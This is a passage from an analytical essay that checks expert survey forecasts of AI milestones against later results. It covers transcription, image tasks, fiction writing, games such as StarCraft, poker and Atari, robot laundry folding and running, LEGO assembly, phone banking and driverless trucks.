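Transcription has a much lower standard. The system must transcribe speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" as well as a typical person can. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a system gets two words wrong and leaves out one in a 50-word passage, its error rate is 6%.

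Half a year before the 2016 survey, the Chinese company Baidu compared its Deep Speech 2 system with paid online workers. Both got about 22% of the words wrong in Indian-accented English. Noise was the main obstacle, since the system also got about 22% wrong on real recordings from noisy places, compared with 12% for the workers.

In October 2016 Microsoft announced human parity on recorded telephone calls, with an error rate of 5.8% against 5.9% for professional transcribers. IBM then had other professionals transcribe the same calls more carefully, and their error rate was 5.1%, so claims of parity depend heavily on how careful the human transcribers are. The calls were also fairly clear and mostly between Americans, so they did not test what the milestone requires.

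OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, was the first widely available system to transcribe noisy speech well. In February 2024, Seung-Eun Kim and colleagues tested it on noisy recordings of people speaking English as a second language and found it at least as accurate as human listeners. But Allison Koenecke and colleagues found the same year that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, whereas a human who can't hear a word will usually leave a gap.

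The milestone is about overall performance, and a typical person also makes many mistakes in a noisy room. It is *met as worded*, with a demonstration date of February 2024, about two months before the 50% year. A judge who wanted a wider range of accents might choose a later date, but Whisper had been available for well over a year by February 2024, so the task was feasible earlier.

### Three tasks with images

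In the scene milestone, a system builds a 3D model from a short video, and the model is good enough to produce a realistic video "from a substantially different angle". Grace and colleagues' example was filming a walk through a house and then generating a video of a walk along a very different path.

NeRF, a method Ben Mildenhall and colleagues published in March 2020, did the main part of this task. It trains a small neural network on images of a scene to give the colour and density of every point in space. To draw a new view, it follows a line from the imaginary camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it. The results looked like real footage, at least near the positions of the original cameras.

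Most tests of such methods held back some of the original images and checked how well the system could recreate them, which doesn't require a very different angle. In 2023 Frederik Warburg and colleagues filmed scenes along two separate paths, built the model from one and tested it on the other. Existing methods produced floating blobs and distorted surfaces. Newer systems use image generators to fill in what the camera missed, but the house example still lacks a clear public test. The milestone is *met in part*, with its core reached almost eight years before the 50% year.

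The single-example milestone requires a system to see one labelled picture of a new object, such as a platypus, and then recognize it in nature photos as well as a typical human can. In a standard test, the system sees one picture from each of five new categories and must sort further pictures into them. The best systems got fewer than half right in June 2016, and a system built by Shell Xu Hu and colleagues got about 95% right in 2022.

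Choosing among five categories is easier than spotting a platypus in a muddy river. Hu's system had also trained on unlabelled pictures that included the test categories, so the objects were not entirely new to it. This milestone is *met in part*, and its core was met more than three years early. The full milestone as worded has been overdue since the end of 2025, because nobody has compared a system with typical people on objects the system had never seen.

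The grouping milestone has fewer conditions. A system trained on labelled pictures must correctly group pictures from completely different classes, and the classes must be similar to those in the ImageNet collection. In February 2020 Kai Han and colleagues trained a system on 882 ImageNet classes and had it group pictures from 30 others. It put 82.5% of them in the right group, and a method by Enrico Fini and colleagues raised this to about 91% the following year.

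Both systems were given the number of groups in advance, which the question neither allows nor forbids. The milestone was *met as worded* in February 2020, about ten months before the raw median forecast. If "correctly" means at least 90%, AI reached it in August 2021, after the forecast date.

### Best-selling fiction

The fiction milestone is to write "a novel or short story" good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. Respondents in 2016 expected this to take 33 years, one of the longest forecasts in that survey, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2023 expected it within ten years.

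Fame matters even more for books than for songs. *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel credited to an unknown writer, Robert Galbraith, had sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain when a newspaper revealed in 2013 that J. K. Rowling had written it. It then went to No. 1 on the *New York Times* list. The text had not changed, so the book was presumably good enough to be a best-seller all along, but its earlier sales did not show this.

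A book can also reach the list without many readers. In August 2017 the newspaper put *Handbook for Mortals*, a first novel by Lani Sarem, at the top of its young adult list, then removed it within a day, after reports of suspicious bulk orders. Since 2023 Amazon has required self-publishing authors to tell it about AI-generated text, but it does not show this information to buyers. An author who used AI heavily might deny it, as Fenix Flexin did, so a largely AI-written best-seller could exist without the public knowing.

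Blind tests avoid these problems because readers judge only the text. In October 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon reported a study in which graduates and students of leading writing programmes competed with AI to imitate 50 award-winning authors. The study's 159 readers compared excerpts of up to 450 words without knowing which were written by AI. When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, readers with professional training strongly preferred the human writing.

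After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI text instead, by odds of nearly two to one for quality and eight to one for similarity to the author's style. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost about $81 per author. A large laboratory could easily do this, so ordinary chatbots are a poor guide to what is feasible.

The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test in August 2025, using very short stories by ChatGPT and by four published authors, including Robin Hobb. Readers did about as well as chance at telling the AI stories from the human ones, and on average they rated the AI stories slightly higher. The stories were far shorter than the authors' usual work, and the readers were internet volunteers, but some of the authors had written best-sellers.

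Neither test involved a long work. A novel of 90,000 words is 200 times as long as the longest excerpts in Chakrabarty's study, and its quality depends on things an excerpt can't show, such as whether the plot holds together and the ending is satisfying. The readers also didn't have to buy a book, finish it or recommend it to a friend, which is how novels become best-sellers. The milestone also allows a short story, which is easier in principle, but single short stories almost never make the list.

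A better test would give readers whole novels under invented names, some by AI and some by authors who regularly make the best-seller list, and record how many people finish each one and want to read the author's next. Until someone runs such a test or an openly AI-written novel sells well, the milestone is *not shown* and is pending against both surveys.

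## Games, where several short forecasts were missed

In March 2016, seven weeks before the first survey opened, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. Perhaps with that match in mind, the respondents expected AI to succeed at some other games very soon. Ten years later, AI has met only one of the nine milestones in this group as worded.

| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | Raw median from the same survey |
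|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 (3 years) | 2020 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 (3.6 years) | 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 (6 years) | 2021 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 (6.6 years) | 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 (8.8 years) | 2026 |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 2026 (10.2 years) | 2026 |
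| Match a novice at a random new game in ten minutes | 2028 (12.4 years) | 2026 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 (14.8 years) | 2026 |
| Beat the best Go players after a human's number of games | 2034 (17.6 years) | 2024 |

The milestones in the last three rows are already overdue according to the raw medians, which Levermore used, but not due for another two to eight years according to the aggregate forecast.

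### StarCraft 2

The StarCraft milestone is for an AI to beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". Each player runs an economy, builds an army and attacks in real time, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units.

DeepMind built AlphaStar for this game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes its training. The system first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players. It then improved over 44 days by playing against copies of itself. Simple self-play can go in circles in StarCraft, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. DeepMind therefore kept a league of old and new versions, and trained some of them only to find weaknesses in the others.

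An early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018. DeepMind (2019) called it the first AI to defeat a top professional. But that version could see everything visible to its units at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. Komincz later beat a new version that had to use a camera. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), he scouted carefully and built an army that could overpower the one kind of unit it relied on.

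The final version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the public European server in the summer of 2019. It saw the game through the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players, but more than a hundred people in Europe alone still ranked above it.

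The ratings give a rough idea of how it would have done against those people. In the formula that Vinyals's team used, the chance of winning is

P(win) = Φ((r − s)/568)

where *r* is AlphaStar's rating, *s* is the opponent's and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlphaStar's rating was 6,275 when it played as Protoss, the best of its three factions. Against someone rated 7,000, roughly the level of the best Europeans at the time, the formula gives it a 10% chance. With its weakest faction, Zerg, the chance is 2%.

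That November, however, Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, lost most of an informal series against AlphaStar at a fan convention. He was using unfamiliar equipment, and a handful of casual games is weak evidence. Champions also prepare for their opponents, which players on the public server could not do because AlphaStar's account was anonymous. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. David Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before and nowhere near world champion level.

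Whether AlphaStar could beat the best StarCraft II players is debatable, but it clearly did not play from video. The game's software sent it an overview map and a list of units with their properties. Vinyals said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* that "it sees numbers". Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that AlphaStar used video input, but DeepMind's paper contradicts this.

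In *StarCraft II* (2017), DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, described using such a list as "cheating" in comparisons with people, because it shows all visible units at once. AlphaStar's camera removed part of that advantage by hiding some details of enemy units outside its view. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study that used the same kind of interface, says that the list and the normal screen do not contain significantly different information.

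The same information can still be much easier to use in one form than in another. A human player has to pick out dozens of overlapping soldiers in a battle, while AlphaStar gets a list of them. Wünsch gave the example of a fight between 32 units and 31, in which the program might detect that it was ahead. He thought such cases were rare. *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026), which describes a collection of recorded matches, treats the camera picture and the list of units as separate kinds of input because the list can include units outside the picture.

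The milestone is therefore *met in part*, because its wording requires the AI to be "given a video of the screen". Without that condition, a lenient judge could count the games against Komincz or Sotala and say the milestone was reached early. AlphaStar achieved the core of it, playing the full game at a professional level, by October 2019, more than two and a half years before the 50% year. The milestone as worded has been late since mid-2022. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents AlphaStar as the landmark result.

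### Poker

In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. Those were two-player games, whereas tables at the World Series of Poker usually seat nine or ten.

In July 2019, Brown and Sandholm, by then working with Facebook, reported Pluribus, a six-player poker program. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). The standard error was 2.5, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. In a second test, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series main event in 2000, also lost, but by a margin small enough to be chance.

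In these tests, Pluribus began every hand with the same number of chips, 100 big blinds. In a tournament like the main event, the compulsory bets keep rising, some players have ten times as many chips as others, and a player who runs out is eliminated. One commenter on Grace's *Atari early* (2020), a post about whether AI had already met some of the milestones, thought the programs probably needed "another level of improvement" to handle a tournament. Another pointed out that the programs did not adapt to exploit bad players, which any professional would do.

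The 2019 main event had 8,569 entrants, so someone ten times as likely to win as the average entrant would win about once in 857 attempts. "Well enough to win" therefore can't mean likely to win. Amateurs have won the event, including the accountant Chris Moneymaker in 2003. If the standard is to play as well as people who have won, Pluribus probably met it.

Poker is *met in part*. Pluribus met the main part of the milestone about half a year before the 50% year, but evidence from a test under tournament rules is missing. Strictly, the milestone has therefore been late since early 2020, though this is one of the least convincing late verdicts in the set.

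### Atari games

In March 2020 DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark. It used the same learning method for every game and had no built-in knowledge of any of them.

The milestone refers to "all Atari games", and there are hundreds, though Grace thought respondents had probably interpreted this more narrowly. She noted that researchers had chosen 50 of the 57 games by a method that should not have favored easy ones, so success on them suggested that a rich laboratory could manage the rest within a year. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible.

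The survey's notes support the narrower reading. For the other Atari milestone, Grace and colleagues told respondents that an earlier DeepMind system had outperformed professional testers "on 47% of games". That figure matches the 23 of 49 games in the system's study on which it beat the testers, so "games" there meant the benchmark. The testers had only about two hours of practice per game and scored far below the world records, but the milestone requires only outperforming professional testers.

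The milestone of Atari against professional testers is therefore *met as worded*, about five years before the 50% year. Levermore judged it unmet in 2023, so a stricter reading is possible.

Skiing was the last game Agent57 mastered, after 78 billion frames of practice. An Atari console shows 60 frames a second, so this is about 41 years of continuous play.

The other Atari milestone limits practice to 20 minutes, or 72,000 frames. Most agents choose an action once every four frames, so they get 18,000 decisions. Researchers who work on fast learning usually allow 100,000 decisions instead:

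100,000 × 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 6,667 seconds, or 111 minutes

In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that their EfficientZero agent reached a median score of 109% on 26 games after that much play. On this scale 0% is random play and 100% is the professional tester's score, so EfficientZero beat the testers on at least half of the games with about as much practice as they had. Successors such as BBF in 2023 and EfficientZero V2 in 2024 raised the average score with the same practice time.

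These agents had more than five times as much practice as the milestone allows, but they were compared with professional testers, and the milestone requires beating only novices. The choice of 26 games also favors the agents, because researchers picked ones on which existing methods could make some progress. No published result seems to show how an agent would do against novices on the full set after 20 minutes of practice. The short practice time is the whole point of the task, so the verdict is *not shown*, and the milestone has been late since early 2023.

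### Angry Birds

AI has still not publicly beaten the best people at Angry Birds, a game in which players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. It looks like the easiest game in the group, and respondents gave it the shortest forecast.

Since 2013, researchers have held a yearly Angry Birds contest in which programs play new levels, followed by a match against humans. Each shot permanently changes the tower, and a slightly different angle may bring down a different wall. A program trained on thousands of old levels may still misjudge a new one. Grace noted in 2020 that the contest's website cited the survey's forecast as pressure to do better.

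Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the milestone was still unmet. They suggested that it might be feasible but that no large organisation had made the effort, since university teams with modest computing power had won most years. The organisers' explanation was that deep learning was poorly suited to the task when a program had only video to work from. Both explanations could be partly right. The verdict is *not shown*, and the milestone has been late since mid-2019, longer than any other in this group.

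### New games, and Go with less practice

The new-game milestone requires a system to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice, after less than ten minutes of game time. The system may train on other games first. The standard is low, because many people are still learning the controls after ten minutes of a difficult game. The limit also applies only to game time, so a slow model could arguably pause the game while computing its next move.

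General agents have made progress on this, but the public tests from 2025 were discouraging. In May, Alex Zhang and colleagues published VideoGameBench, a benchmark in which models try to finish well-known games from the 1990s using only the screen image and a short description. The best model completed 0.48% of the benchmark. In November, DeepMind announced SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It did much better than its predecessor in games it had not trained on, but by DeepMind's figures it still failed most of the tasks in them.

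Neither study compared the agent with novices who had played for only ten minutes, and finishing a whole game is a much harder goal. Models have also improved a lot since then, so these results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The milestone is *not shown* and is pending until 2028.

In the best public results for Go, the system still trained on far more games than the milestone allows. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to none. It had trained on 4.9 million games against itself, about a twentieth of the hundred million that Grace and colleagues estimated for AlphaGo, but about a hundred times Lee's 50,000.

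A program could get more out of each game by analysing its positions repeatedly, as professionals do. It is unclear whether that would close a hundredfold gap, and few people have had a reason to find out, because a computer can easily play extra practice games. This milestone too is *not shown*, and is pending until 2034.

### Explaining moves and finding physical laws

The explanation milestone requires a system to explain, for any computer game a machine can play well, why the machine played as it did. The explanation must seem short and complete to a non-expert. Levermore and the judges in Alexander's comparison both counted the milestone as met, and ChatGPT could certainly produce explanations that felt complete.

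An explanation can feel complete and still be wrong. If a chess program sacrifices a knight, a language model can produce the explanation that this opens lines against the king, but the program may have calculated that every other move loses a pawn 20 moves later. A layman can't tell which explanation is true. Read literally, the milestone only requires the explanation to feel complete, but one that has nothing to do with the program's calculation doesn't really explain its choice.

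The real reason for a move may sometimes be hard to put simply. Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were not in ordinary human games. Four grandmasters solved more puzzles based on these concepts after studying examples, but such examples are far from a concise explanation for a beginner. The milestone is *met in part*, with its core reached in November 2022. The 50% year passed in late summer 2026 without a test of whether such explanations are accurate across many games, so the full milestone is only just late.

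The physics milestone requires a system to spend time in a virtual world and then output the differential equations that govern it. Grace and colleagues gave the example of an agent in a game engine that experiments with a ball and writes down Newton's laws of motion.

Part of this was possible well before the survey. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson reported a program that derived laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums, but people had set up the experiments and chosen what to measure. A language model has already been trained on Newton's laws, so it could write them down without looking at the ball.

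Tianshi Zheng and colleagues dealt with this in October 2025 by altering the laws. In each of the 324 tasks in their NewtonBench, a model runs its own experiments on a simulated system and then states the formula behind it. The best models often succeeded with simple systems, but did much worse as the systems became more complex or the measurements noisier. The tasks named the relevant quantities in advance, and most of the answers were ordinary formulas rather than differential equations. The physical laws milestone is therefore *met in part*. Its core was reached more than five years before the 50% year, but the full milestone is still pending.

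### Feasible but never tried

The survey asked what a rich laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, but after 2019 the rich laboratories mostly worked on other things. DeepMind considered the StarCraft challenge complete, and it had already retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017. Vinyals later helped lead development of Google's Gemini models, and Brown moved to OpenAI to work on reasoning models. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (Risi and Preuss, 2020) noted that researchers had begun to apply methods from games to robotics and chemical synthesis.

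The lack of a demonstration can be much stronger evidence that a task was infeasible if someone would probably have demonstrated it once it was feasible. Suppose a task had a 50% chance of being feasible by a certain date, and nobody has demonstrated it. If there was a 90% chance that someone would have demonstrated it if it was feasible, the probability that it was feasible falls from 50% to about 9%. If that chance was only 10%, the probability falls to about 47%.

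Of the milestones judged late, poker depends most on whether a milestone counts as reached when it becomes feasible or only when someone demonstrates it. Computing the main strategy for Pluribus cost about $144 at cloud prices, so a laboratory could probably have easily repeated the work for larger tables and unequal stacks of chips by 2020.

StarCraft is less certain. DeepMind ran 16,000 games at once for each of the 12 agents in training, or 192,000 in all, and drawing the screen for every game would have taken a lot of computing power. It could instead have trained a separate network to turn the screen image into a list of units. That might have taken less than a year, but AlphaStar would also have had to improve enough to beat the very best players.

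Teams tried the Angry Birds milestone every year, so their failures are some evidence that AI could not yet reach it, though weaker evidence than a failure by DeepMind would be. The conclusion that the 20-minute Atari milestone was missed is somewhat firmer, because many well-funded groups compete to make agents learn faster. However, the usual test allows 111 minutes, so researchers have little reason to tune an agent for 20.

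Levermore's impression that AI had progressed more slowly in games than the experts expected may therefore partly reflect what laboratories chose to work on. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2019 survey by asking researchers when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". Respondents gave the Angry Birds milestone an even chance by late 2022. That forecast was still too early, even though the question required them to allow for the possibility that nobody would work on it.

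## Physical tasks and whole occupations

Respondents in 2016 expected robots to fold clothes as fast as a shop worker by around the start of 2022 and to outrun the best human runners in 2028. But a two-legged robot ran a half-marathon faster than the human world record in April 2026, while robots still fold clothes slowly.

| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | 50% year in the 2023 survey |
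|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 2022 (5.6 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Provide phone banking services | 2024 (8.2 years) | 2028 or earlier |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 (8.4 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2028 (11.8 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Wire a new home | not asked | 2040 (17 years) |

### Folding laundry

A robot reaches the laundry milestone when it can fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Cloth is difficult to fold because it has no fixed shape, so a robot has to find the sleeves of a crumpled shirt before it can fold it. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels, but took about 25 minutes per towel.

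| Demonstration | What the robot folded | Speed | Reliability | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedFolding, October 2022 | Crumpled garments, some of them new to it | 30 to 40 an hour | 93% success | None reported |
| DYNA-1, April 2025 | Napkins | About 33 an hour | 99.4% success | None, according to the company |
| Figure's humanoid, August 2025 | Towels | Not given | Not given | None, according to the company |
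| Dyna's robot at a trade fair, January 2026 | Garments | Slow | Up to five tries to catch a corner | None |
| Weave's robots, February 2026 | T-shirts, long sleeves, shorts, trousers | Not given | Not given | Remote staff step in |

SpeedFolding, a two-armed system built by researchers at Berkeley and in Germany, was much faster than earlier robots, which folded three to six garments an hour. For comparison, Michigan Public (2022) cited a dry cleaner's estimate that a person takes about 20 minutes to fold an average load. If a load contains 30 items, the person folds 90 an hour, more than twice the robot's speed. Someone who folds clothes for a living is presumably faster still.

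The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* repeated the start-up Dyna Robotics' claim that DYNA-1 works at 60% of human speed. At that ratio, 800 napkins in 24 hours implies that a person folds about 56 an hour, or one every 65 seconds. That seems very slow, unless the fold is elaborate or the human rate includes breaks. Napkins are also easier to fold than clothes because they are all the same shape. The same is true of the towels in Figure's video, which Ngo (2025) described in *US humanoid robot folds laundry with human-like precision for first time*.

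Dyna's robot folded real garments in front of a reporter at the CES trade fair. The heise article *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself* (2026) said the robot slowly folded them into perfect rectangles without human intervention.

Among clothes-folding robots in actual use, those of the start-up Weave handle the widest range of clothes. They fold customers' washing in a San Francisco laundromat, and a model made by another company, Physical Intelligence, controls them. According to Physical Intelligence (2026), including Weave's data in the model's early training cut missed grasps by 42% and halved how often remote specialists had to intervene. The robots therefore still needed some help, and neither company compared them with a shop worker.

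Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated laundry as one of the two household tasks closest to real-world use, partly because Physical Intelligence's models had worked in unfamiliar homes. But they found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. They do not consider this the main obstacle to selling robots, since a machine can make up for being slow by working 20 hours a day, though speed is half of the milestone's standard.

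The laundry milestone is *met in part*. By October 2022, about nine months after the 50% year, robots could fold varied clothes with fair reliability, which is the core of the task. They still don't fold as fast as a human, so the full milestone has been overdue since the start of 2022. This gap is fairly strong evidence that the full task is not yet feasible, because several well-funded companies use laundry as their showpiece and would gain a lot from matching human speed.

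### Running 5 km

The running milestone requires a bipedal robot to beat the fastest human runners "in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". In 2021 Cassie, a pair of robot legs developed at Oregon State University, ran 5 km outdoors in about 53 minutes. The human road record is 12 minutes 49 seconds.

Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2025. The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only 6 of the 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). A year later, more than 100 teams entered. Lightning, a robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, beating the human record of about 57 minutes that Jacob Kiplimo had set the month before, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*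 (2026).

People run faster over 5 km than over a half-marathon, so beating the half-marathon record doesn't automatically mean beating the 5 km record. Lightning's average pace settles the matter:

50 min 26 s × 5 ÷ 21.1 ≈ 11 min 57 s

At that pace it would run 5 km in 52 seconds less than the human record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. It must have run at least one 5 km stretch of the course faster than the record, even if it sprinted the leftover last kilometre.

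The longer race is also harder on the robot. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that motors could already power short runs, but that the difficulty of cooling them limited longer ones. Honor solved this by pumping liquid around the motors. A robot that can keep cool for 21 km should have no trouble running 5 km.

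One of Honor's remote-controlled robots crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but Macao News (2026) reported that the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which makes it about 58 minutes. Only 38% of the entries steered themselves, and the rest had human pilots. Lightning steered itself, so its run counts as a result for AI.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called the race a "stupid publicity stunt" in Scientific American. He objected that the organisers had mapped the course in advance, that support crews followed the robots, and that none of the robots could have run safely among people. The robots had their own lane, apart from about 12,000 human runners, according to Gizmodo's *This Goofy Humanoid Robot Can Run a Half Marathon Faster Than You*.

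These are good reasons not to infer that a robot can walk through a crowded market, but they matter less for the milestone, which requires only a win in a street race. Human champions also run on closed roads along a marked route they can study beforehand.

Sources disagree about which robot fell near the finish. Scientific American and New Atlas both wrote that the winner hit a barricade and that staff helped it up, whereas BroBible (2026) wrote that the remote-controlled robot fell. The result holds either way, because two other self-steering robots finished in about 51 and 53 minutes, and even the slower one averaged about 12 minutes 34 seconds per 5 km.

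The running milestone was *met as worded* on 19 April 2026, about two years before the 50% year. A strict judge might require an actual 5 km race against elite runners, though the outcome seems in little doubt. In August 2026 another robot, Tiangong Ultra, ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.6 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record. The winning time a year earlier was 6 minutes 34.4 seconds, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*.

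Because the survey allows a year's work, the 5 km task may already have been feasible in April 2025, though that would have been hard to guess from the Beijing race, which most of the robots could not finish.

Respondents expected the running milestone to take twice as long as the laundry milestone. Ding thinks people misjudge which is harder for robots because they themselves find running fast hard and folding a shirt easy. A running robot repeats nearly the same movement thousands of times, and engineers can design its whole body around that movement. Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for an investment fund, said in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that the record-breaking robots had no hands and were "barely humanoid".

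Alan Fern, who helped build Cassie, saw better engineering and more investment in the Beijing race, but no scientific advance. The milestone therefore came early mainly because Chinese companies suddenly put a lot of effort into it, the opposite of what happened with Angry Birds.

### LEGO and house wiring

The LEGO milestone requires a robot with general-purpose hardware to build "any LEGO set" from its pieces and instructions. A large set can have thousands of pieces, some of them tiny, and the robot must attach each one without breaking what it has already built. It must also follow the pictures in the booklet and notice its mistakes.

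In 2025 Philip Huang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had two robot arms build custom LEGO models together, but the arms used tools designed for gripping LEGO bricks, and software planned the work from a digital model. That September the start-up Generalist AI showed a robot copying brick structures that a person had just built. The robot relied less on special equipment, but the structures were tiny and it had no instruction booklet to follow.

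Assembling flat-pack furniture is a similar problem with larger parts, and Rivière and Denain put it at an "early research stage". In the best demonstration they found, the robot positioned planks of a single type and a person drove in all the screws. The LEGO milestone is *not shown* and has been late since the autumn of 2024. Few companies would profit from building LEGO sets, but many are working on assembly in general, so the lack of a demonstration is moderately good evidence that the task is still too hard.

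Wiring a new home combines most of these difficulties. An electrician drills through the frame, pulls cable through the holes, fixes boxes to the walls, strips and connects the wires, and tests the circuits. In the survey question, the robot gets the same information about the house as a person would, but no other help.

Robots can do a few related tasks. Rivière and Denain cite one system that plugged in four kinds of rigid connector without failing, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids attach connectors on flexible cables at human speed with 99% reliability. But factory cables arrive in the same place every time, while a building site changes daily. This milestone is *not shown* and is pending until 2040.

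Robots may still improve faster than specialists expect. Scientific American reported on a list of 15 everyday challenges, such as opening a door with a key, which the roboticist Benjie Holson expected to remain unsolved for years. Physical Intelligence's robot completed 11 of them within months. According to Rivière and Denain, though, it succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across these tasks, and for most of them the company had collected up to nine hours of task-specific training data. That success rate would be far too low for wiring a house, which requires hundreds of connections.

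### Phone banking

The phone banking milestone requires a system to serve customers as well as human operators can, including with unusual requests such as replacing a bank card, "without annoying customers more than humans". It does not require a robot.

The best early evidence came in February 2024 from Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence. Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes instead of eleven. These are the company's own figures for text chats, and the assistant may have received the easier requests. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive said the drive to cut costs had lowered quality, and the company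 began hiring people again.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia tried a voice system on actual phone calls. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts, saying the system had reduced the number of calls its staff received. The staff union said calls were increasing, and in August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. As this case shows, outsiders can't easily judge such systems from a company's first announcement.

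Hard requests also remain a problem. In March 2026 Quan Shi and colleagues published a test in which an agent must find a bank's rules among about 700 documents and then carry out the customer's request. The best models completed only about a quarter of the tasks, but the tasks were deliberately difficult and no human operators took the test.

Customers may be annoyed just because they are talking to a machine. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment in which a Chinese financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan. A voice bot that did not identify itself sold as many loans as the company's skilled staff. When it said at the start that it was a bot, sales fell by nearly 80%.

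Sales calls differ from service calls, and people have grown more used to AI since 2019. But under the milestone's wording, annoyance counts whatever its cause, so a system could answer perfectly and still fail. A fair test would randomly assign callers to a person or a disclosed AI, have both handle every kind of request, and compare complaints as well as solved problems. Without such a test, phone banking is rated *met in part*. If Klarna's figures are right, AI reached the core of the milestone in February 2024, about six months before the 50% year, but the milestone as worded has been overdue since that August.

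### Why whole occupations are harder to judge

The surveys asked about three occupations that involve physical work, alongside that of AI researcher.

| Occupation | 50% year in the 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 50% year in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | Later than in 2023 | About 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Later than in 2023 | 2035 or earlier |
| Surgeon | 2053 | Later than in 2023 | Between 2053 and 2116 |

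Grace and colleagues gave exact years only for the 2016 survey. The 2023 dates are inferred from the order of forecasts in their later chart, where truck driver sits between two tasks they put at 12 years. All three forecasts were later in both newer surveys than in 2016.

The 2016 answers also depended on where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to replace retail salespeople within 10 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 20. The two groups almost agreed on truck drivers, at 10.2 and 10.6 years.

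For an occupation to be fully automated, machines must do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Unlike a milestone, an occupation has no list of conditions, so a judge has to decide which tasks belong to the job. Besides driving on motorways, a truck driver checks the brakes, secures the load, reverses into narrow loading bays and deals with burst tyres. If a machine does all the motorway driving and a person does the rest, the machine has transformed the occupation but has not fully automated it.

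Rare failures also matter more. An afternoon of testing can show that a robot folds shirts well, but a truck's safety depends on accidents that happen once in many millions of miles. The law may also require a person to supervise, which would prevent anyone from demonstrating that a machine can work alone. The forecasts are about when machines could do the work, but most of the evidence about occupations comes from where machines are already used.

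### Driverless trucks

In December 2021 the company TuSimple sent a truck about 80 miles along public roads in Arizona at night with nobody on board. One car scouted the road several miles ahead, and another followed, ready to stop the truck.

Regular driverless trucking on public highways began in the spring of 2025, when Aurora Innovation started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston. Less than a month later, the truck's manufacturer asked for a person in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed but said this observer did not drive. The company's remote staff can send a truck guidance, for instance about a closed lane, but cannot steer it.

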